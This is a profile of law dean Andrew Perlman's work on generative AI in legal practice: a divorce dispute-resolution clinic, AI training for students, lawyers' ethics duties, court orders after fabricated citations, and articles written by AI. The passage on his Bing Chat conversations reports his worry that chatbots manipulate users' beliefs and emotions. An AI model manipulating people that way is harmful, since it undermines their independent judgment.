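In July 2024 Suffolk and the American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit that provides arbitration and mediation, announced a clinic for "low-contest" divorces, in which the spouses agree on most points. Suffolk University's *American Arbitration Association and Suffolk Law Launch Online Dispute Resolution Innovation Clinic* (2024) describes how rejected filings from people without lawyers add to the court's backlog. Online dispute resolution lets them work through the issues on a website and make fewer trips to court.

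The Massachusetts Probate and Family Court receives more than 100,000 filings a year, and about 75 percent involve at least one person without a lawyer, according to Suffolk's January 2026 announcement. Three months later, Suffolk University's *Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly Reports on Clinic Innovations* (2026) gave the same percentage for "tens of thousands" of domestic relations filings, so it is unclear which cases the estimate covers. "Currently, the documents are a mess," Perlman said in ABA Journal's *Class Is in Session*. He said the clinic would use generative AI to help people complete the paperwork, and that this would dramatically reduce the cost of a divorce.

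The clinic opened in August 2025 under John Casey, a retired chief justice of the same court. Its first eight students spent the fall observing hearings, mediations and filing counters. The American Arbitration Association's *From Observation to Innovation* describes a notice requiring a couple to correct their papers because they had left two boxes unchecked. The students also filled in joint divorce petition forms as fictional couples. They found it easy to leave out assets, report the wrong weekly income or misunderstand the clauses that affect whether a court can later change the agreement.

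They recommended that the software ask for one fact at a time, offer to rephrase a confusing question, and make people pause before a major legal commitment. In the spring they gave brief legal advice to real clients and helped them with financial statements, affidavits and divorce papers.

The software has taken longer. The original plan was to adapt ODR.com, the arbitration association's own platform, according to Suffolk University's *Suffolk Law Names Former Chief Justice of Family Court* (2025). By July 2026 the team was adapting Civily, which the Australian company Portable already runs in Australia. In January, Suffolk expected students to begin using the tools they had built to represent clients that winter. In April, Casey predicted that the tools would "revolutionize what is happening in the Family Court". By then students had customized a platform to take couples through custody,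 support and property and produce a separation agreement for a judge to review.

In July the American Arbitration Association still described the software as in development and did not say how many couples had used it to divorce. The clinic has trained eight students and helped some litigants in person. Any effect on the court's workload is still a prediction.

### Teaching students to use AI

Since fall 2025, Suffolk has required all first-year students to complete a track on generative AI in their Legal Practice Skills course. They watch videos from Hotshot, a training company for lawyers, and do exercises in class. The topics include what large language models can and can't do, a lawyer's ethical duties, and how lawyers use AI in particular fields. Students who finish get a certificate they can show employers. In Suffolk University's *Suffolk Law Partners with Hotshot for Required AI Course*,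 O'Leary says the school can't ignore that incoming students already use these tools.

Suffolk says it was the first law school to require all incoming students to take the Hotshot track. The claim is narrow because Case Western Reserve had made a different AI course mandatory in February 2025.

Suffolk also added three AI electives in 2024–25. In one, Colarusso's students argued simulated versions of open cases such as *New York Times v. Microsoft*. He built a bot that reads the briefs and questions students as a judge would, so that they could practice before arguing in class. Students also had to share two of their AI conversations with him each week. Colarusso found that he could follow their reasoning in a way he never could before, which he called "the exact opposite of what everyone worries these tools will do".

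Perlman shares the worry, and in National Law Review's *The Law School Deans Driving AI Innovation in Legal Education* (2026) he warns of "cognitive offloading", the temptation for students to hand AI the analytical work through which lawyers become experts. He calls this the "central pedagogical challenge of this moment" and says schools need to find the "right balance". Adam Chilton, dean of the University of Chicago Law School, is more definite, saying that students must first learn to think deeply without machines.

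Suffolk teaches the tools in the first semester, when students are just learning to read cases, so the risk Perlman describes is probably greatest then. But waiting a year would not stop them from using ChatGPT at home. Colarusso's method is promising because it lets a teacher see where the student's thinking stops and the AI's output begins, though his evidence is his own impression of one class. The method would also take a lot of time with a large first-year class.

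### Rankings and results

Perlman made National Jurist's list in 2024 and again in 2026. Law schools nominate candidates and deans vote, so the list mainly measures his reputation among other deans. The magazine has also twice ranked Suffolk first for legal technology, and Bloomberg Law named the concentration a top ten innovator in 2023. These awards are good evidence that people outside Suffolk have noticed the programs, but applicants can learn little from the awards about what students gain from the programs.

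Suffolk points to successful graduates of the programs, including a company founder who won an investment on *Shark Tank* and the director of a large law firm's innovation lab. But a few successes can't show how the typical graduate does. It would be more useful to compare LIT students' jobs and bar exam results with those of classmates who had similar grades, but Suffolk's announcements don't include these figures.

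In his first year as dean, Perlman also expanded the school's help with the bar exam, hiring more tutors and arranging a discount on a commercial review course. Massachusetts changed its exam in 2018, which makes it harder to judge his effect by comparing pass rates before and after.

### Other routes to a law license

Perlman has also worked on what the bar exam should cover and on whether new lawyers should have to take it. He helped choose the content of the next version of the exam as a member of a committee of the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam most states use. He also co-chaired a Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court subcommittee on alternatives to the exam, according to Suffolk University's *Rethinking the Bar Exam and LSAT*. He advised the Law School Admission Council on another way to get into law school.

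So far Massachusetts has kept its bar exam requirement and adopted a new exam. In March 2025 the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court announced that the NextGen bar exam would replace the current test in July 2028 (*Supreme Judicial Court Justices Adopt the NextGen Bar Examination Effective July 2028*, 2025). The new exam puts more emphasis on the basic skills of a new lawyer, and by March 2025, 38 jurisdictions had announced that they would use it. It may not be any easier to pass, since the court chose a passing score of 620 as the equivalent of the current 270 (*NextGen Bar Examination Passing Score*).

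The announcement did not offer a route to bar admission without an exam. In May 2026, the Massachusetts *Supreme Judicial Court Rules* still provided for admission by written exam or by motion, a procedure for lawyers already licensed elsewhere.

New Mexico went further in 2026. Its law graduates will be able to qualify by working under a lawyer's supervision and submitting a portfolio of that work, according to Law360 Pulse's *New Mexico Joins States With Alternative Atty License Paths*. A portfolio shows how a graduate handles real legal work, which a written exam can only imitate, but the state must find enough supervisors and make sure graders apply the same standard.

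## What does Perlman say about AI in law?

Perlman expects generative AI, which produces text or other content in response to a prompt, to be "the most important technology ever invented for the legal profession". He said this in 2024 on Talk Justice, a podcast about access to justice, where he also argued that the existing ethics rules work well for generative AI.

### The ChatGPT paper

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A colleague told Perlman about it a few days later, and on 5 December he used it to write most of *The Implications of ChatGPT for Legal Services and Society* (Perlman, 2023) in about an hour. He says he wrote the prompts, abstract and headings, and a preface and epilogue covering events up to early 2023. ChatGPT produced nearly all the rest, and he left its text unedited.

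Perlman structured the paper around four uses that the tool listed in an early answer: legal research, drafting documents, giving the public legal information, and legal analysis. He asked it for a Supreme Court brief defending same-sex marriage, questions for the plaintiff in a car accident case, a contract for the sale of a property, and a will. He also posed as a parent in a dispute with a school district over a child's special education plan.

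He conceded that the results were incomplete and sometimes problematic. The explanation of personal jurisdiction, a court's power over a particular defendant, left out enough to mislead a reader. He thought the brief, the will and a complaint for a car accident case would not help most people much as they stood. Some of the mistakes are easy to spot. ChatGPT addressed the complaint to a Massachusetts "Court of Common Pleas", which the state no longer has. Another mistake is the claim in one answer that ChatGPT is "not capable of writing a college paper", although it wrote most of the paper in which that answer appears.

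In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, which ran on a more advanced model. Perlman gave it 15 hard multiple-choice questions on legal ethics, and it got 12 right. He also tried it on a civil procedure exam and concluded that it performed at the level of a "B/B+ law student". Fifteen questions are too few to support a precise grade, and the essay he printed has obvious flaws. It puts the lawsuit in the wrong federal district in Florida and refers to an accident that isn't in the facts. It also gives both possible answers on whether the court has power over the defendant and doesn't choose between them. Perlman expected such limits to be temporary, and his examples are now mainly of historical interest.

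In the epilogue, Perlman predicted that AI wouldn't eliminate the need for lawyers but would bring "the end of lawyering as we know it". He thought clients with complex problems would still want a lawyer's judgment, but would want that lawyer to use AI. He expected a bigger change for simpler matters, where people could use AI to help themselves and each lawyer could serve far more clients. This would address some of the unmet need for legal help that he had studied at the ABA.

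He was more worried about what AI could do outside law. After long conversations with Bing Chat, he wrote that perhaps the biggest threat was how well such tools can manipulate people's beliefs and emotions. He felt this effect himself, even though he knew he was dealing with software, and he was sure someone would use such tools to shape how people think and behave.

W. Bradley Wendel, who had worked with Perlman on the Ethics 20/20 commission, reviewed the paper for Jotwell in May 2023. Wendel had long doubted that technology would fundamentally change the market for legal services, and had argued that legal decisions involve moral judgments that existing technology could not model, but he was "no longer so sure". He wrote that if a chatbot could guide a parent through a school dispute as well as a lawyer could, the profession's monopoly on that work would be much harder to justify. Perlman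 had not shown that a chatbot could do this, because he printed its advice without comparing it with a lawyer's.

### Using a chatbot under the existing rules

*The Legal Ethics of Generative AI* (2024) goes through the Model Rules one at a time. Suppose a lawyer wants a chatbot to draft a memo on whether a client can stop a former employee from starting a rival company. The lawyer has the employment contract, a customer list and some angry emails.

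A lawyer should not paste a client's confidential information into an ordinary consumer chatbot, because the company that runs it can usually read the prompts and train its models on them. Perlman offers several ways around this. The lawyer can ask about the law in general terms and leave out the client's facts, or pay for a version whose contract keeps the prompts private. A firm can also build its own tool, which may cost less than lawyers expect. One law firm projected under $10,000 a year. The client can also give informed consent, but Perlman doubts that this is always possible when neither lawyer nor client understands the technology.

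Even with a secure AI tool, a lawyer may have to tell the client about using it. Model Rule 1.4 requires lawyers to consult clients about the means they use, and Perlman finds it unclear whether using AI to draft a memo is important enough to require consultation. For now, he advises telling clients about any use beyond basic autocomplete. He expects this to become unnecessary as the tools become common.

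The lawyer then has to check the draft. Perlman compares the chatbot to a paralegal or an inexperienced summer associate, a law student working at the firm for a few months. A lawyer can use either even if the chance of error is high, but must then review the work more carefully. He also suggests reading studies of how often a given tool "hallucinates", or makes things up. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues found rates of 17 to 33 percent for legal research tools that look up documents before answering. Newer versions may do better, but a lawyer would have been unwise to trust the tools in that study just because they were made for lawyers.

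If a memo would once have taken five hours and now takes one with an AI tool, including the checking, a lawyer who bills by the hour can charge for one hour. The lawyer can also pass on the actual cost of the tool, as firms do with online research. The 2012 comment on competence advises lawyers to weigh a tool's benefits and risks, and a lawyer who does so and decides to write the memo without AI has also complied.

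The ABA's ethics committee reached similar conclusions in Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024. The committee wrote that lawyers need not become experts but must have a "reasonable understanding" of the particular tool they use. In its billing example, a lawyer who spends 15 minutes entering facts into a program that drafts a court document may charge for that time and for the time spent reviewing the draft.

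Perlman and the committee differ on disclosure, review and fees. Perlman advises lawyers to tell clients about any substantial use of AI, at least for now, while the committee says this depends on the facts of each case. He wants lawyers to review everything carefully, while the committee accepts less checking for some tools designed for legal work, especially if the lawyer has used them before. Perlman predicts that AI will push firms away from hourly billing. The committee goes further, warning that it may be unreasonable to charge the same flat fee for work that AI has made much faster, according to LawNext. A firm therefore can't count on keeping all the savings by switching to flat fees.

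### Do courts need special rules for AI?

In June 2023 a federal judge in New York sanctioned lawyers who had cited fictitious cases generated by ChatGPT. Around that time, other judges began to issue standing orders (instructions that apply to every case before a judge) on the use of AI. Perlman thinks most of these orders are too broad and all are unnecessary.

His clearest target is an order by Judge Michael Newman in Ohio, which bans the use of AI to prepare any court filing and exempts only search engines. Read literally, this covers the spellchecker in Microsoft Word and the software that lawyers use to sort electronic evidence. Orders that only require disclosure of AI use have the same problem to a lesser degree. Word suggested ways to finish his sentences while he was writing the article, and he asks whether a lawyer would have to disclose that. He also sees no reason to make lawyers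 tell a court that they used AI to brainstorm.

Judge Brantley Starr in Texas gave the fullest defense of special rules for AI. He wrote that AI tools invent quotations and citations and may be biased. He added that lawyers swear an oath to set aside their prejudices and uphold the law, while these systems "hold no allegiance to any client" or to the truth. Perlman answers that this reasoning "proves too much", since summer associates also make mistakes and courts don't ask for a special certificate when one of them drafts a brief. The lawyer who signs the brief is responsible for it under Rule 11, the federal rule that requires a reasonable inquiry before filing.

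The comparison is a good argument against a ban, but a weaker one against the order by Starr that Perlman quotes. That version requires lawyers to certify that they have read the judge's requirements and are responsible for their filings, whether or not AI drafted them. This is close to a reminder, and Perlman says that reminders arguably do no harm. A reminder was also useful in 2023 because many lawyers didn't know that a chatbot could invent a convincing case, whereas they knew what mistakes to expect from a law student.

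Courts at first moved toward Perlman's view. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had proposed making lawyers certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. In June 2024 it dropped the proposal and told lawyers to check their filings "as the rules already require". Conley (2025), in *Understanding the Duty of Competence for Attorneys Using Generative AI*, found that standing orders on AI seemed to be declining. She agrees with Perlman that ethical duties are a better tool, but considers Rule 11 too blunt because courts can use it to sanction a lawyer who files invented cases, but probably not one who relied on AI and missed a good argument.

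Meanwhile, courts found more fake citations. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions in which a party relied on material that AI had made up. It had 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90 percent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026). Some of the increase may reflect better detection, and the database includes cases in which people represented themselves.

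These numbers show that the threat of sanctions has not stopped the problem, but not that disclosure orders would have. A lawyer who doesn't check citations may sign a certificate just as carelessly. A fair test would compare courts that have such orders with similar courts that don't. Perlman's case that many orders are too broad has held up better than his claim that courts need nothing new. One state amended its court rules in 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". That rule applies to citations, so it avoids his objection to rules about software, although he might still call it redundant.

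He is also cautious about regulating AI in general. On Talk Justice, he warned that regulators can do more harm than good with a new technology and should first check what existing law covers, though he accepted that doing nothing also has serious risks. He joined the legal and regulatory working group of a Massachusetts AI task force in 2024, according to Suffolk University's *Suffolk Deans Provide Support to State's New AI Task Force* (2024), but the task force mainly aimed to help businesses adopt AI. He has no known public statement on any particular AI law outside the legal profession. His general advice leaves open what to do about manipulation, which rules for lawyers mostly can't address.

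### Could lawyers have to use AI?

Perlman argues that the duty of competence may one day require lawyers to use generative AI. He thinks clients will eventually wonder about a lawyer who starts their documents from a blank screen, as they would now about one who used a typewriter. He cites email as a precedent. Bar associations once warned that using it might breach confidentiality, but some states now require lawyers to have an email address to keep their licenses.

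A duty to use AI could arise without any change to the rules. An official comment on Model Rule 1.1 measures a lawyer's methods against those of competent practitioners, so the standard changes as most lawyers change how they work. But email is cheap and does the same thing for everyone, while the value of an AI tool depends on the task and on how much checking it needs. A duty would therefore probably arise first for particular jobs, such as searching a million documents, and much later for legal work in general.

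Several bar bodies have accepted the possibility. In Opinion 512, the ABA committee suggested that lawyers might eventually have to use AI to do certain tasks competently. The District of Columbia Bar wrote in 2024 that using AI may become standard practice. The Kentucky Bar Association, as quoted by Conley, was the most direct, writing that as the technology develops, not using an available tool "may constitute a failure to meet the lawyer's duty" of competence. None of the three said that working without AI is incompetent now. Their opinions are also advisory, so they are weaker support than a court ruling against a lawyer who refused to use AI would be.

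Perlman has been less consistent about timing. In 2023 he wrote that lawyers would "soon" need these tools to stay competitive. A year later, he wrote that using them would "almost certainly" not become an ethical duty soon. These claims are compatible, since a lawyer can lose business without breaking a rule, but he sounded less enthusiastic. In September 2024 he predicted that in two years AI would be affecting legal practice but would not have revolutionized it, and that the real transformation was closer to ten years away.

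Those two years are now over. By June 2026, according to National Law Review, law firms were adopting AI tools at scale and some were building their own. That is at least as much change as he predicted. He told the magazine that AI was "the most consequential technology in the history of the legal profession", which is close to his view in 2024. He described skill with AI as a way for new lawyers to stand out, but did not call it a duty or give a new date for when it would become one.

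### Articles written by AI

Perlman has twice repeated his 2022 experiment on his own profession. In December 2024 he asked ChatGPT, running OpenAI's o1 model, for a "novel conception of the future of legal scholarship". The model wrote all of the resulting article except the epilogue, according to TaxProf Blog's *AI-Generated Legal Scholarship*. The article proposes that scholars use AI to find hidden patterns in court decisions and to test arguments, but decide for themselves which ideas are worth pursuing. Perlman thought it showed the creativity of "a competent legal scholar", as quoted in JD Journal's *Law Professor Explores Generative AI's Potential in Legal Scholarship* (2025). In *The End of Legal Scholarship?*, Wald (2026) was less impressed and thought it read more like an outline.

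In June 2026 Perlman tried again with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the work took less than an hour. In his prompt, reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *Perlman* (2026), he demanded a groundbreaking theory that would appeal to the most selective law reviews, with dense and "carefully vetted" footnotes. The article argues that professors no longer have a good reason to spend hundreds of hours on research and writing that AI can do in minutes. They would instead ask good questions, check the answers, and stake their reputations on the positions they endorse.

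Perlman thought the ideas and prose "far stronger" than in 2024. Wald agreed. He found the article persuasive and wrote that he could not have told from its arguments that AI had written it, though he knew this before he started reading, so it was not a blind test. He also found the article full of jargon, which he blamed on the law reviews it imitated, and wrote that the footnotes were "not quite there". The AI had been asked for vetted footnotes, but a person still needed to check them.

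In ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence have a role in legal scholarship?*, Perlman said law reviews should judge an article by its quality, accuracy and sophistication, and that whether the author used AI "shouldn't be relevant". He takes the same view of court filings, though he has been open about using AI in his own experiments. Nachman Gutowski, a law professor in Las Vegas, wants law reviews to encourage disclosure. In his November 2024 survey, 68 percent of the journals that replied had no policy on AI, and many never replied. In an essay summarized in TaxProf Blog's *McGinnis* (2026), McGinnis argues that authors should disclose the methods readers need to evaluate or reproduce a claim, but not the whole history of how they wrote the article.

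The middle position seems the most practical. Judging an article on its merits takes a lot of work because someone has to look up hundreds of footnotes, and students do most of this at American law reviews. If they know that AI wrote the footnotes, they know to check those most carefully.

Smith (2026) takes a different line in *Generative AI and the Purpose of Legal Scholarship*, objecting that an obsession with quantity, citations and prestige hides what scholars gain from the slow work of writing. They develop knowledge, work with colleagues, become better writers and have fun, and they may lose much of this if AI does the work. Perlman could accept this argument and still be right about how to judge submissions, because it gives editors no reason to reject a good article. But Smith's worry about professors is close to Perlman's worry that law students will hand their thinking to AI. Professors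 start with expertise that students lack, but they also have to keep learning, and writing is one of the main ways they do it.
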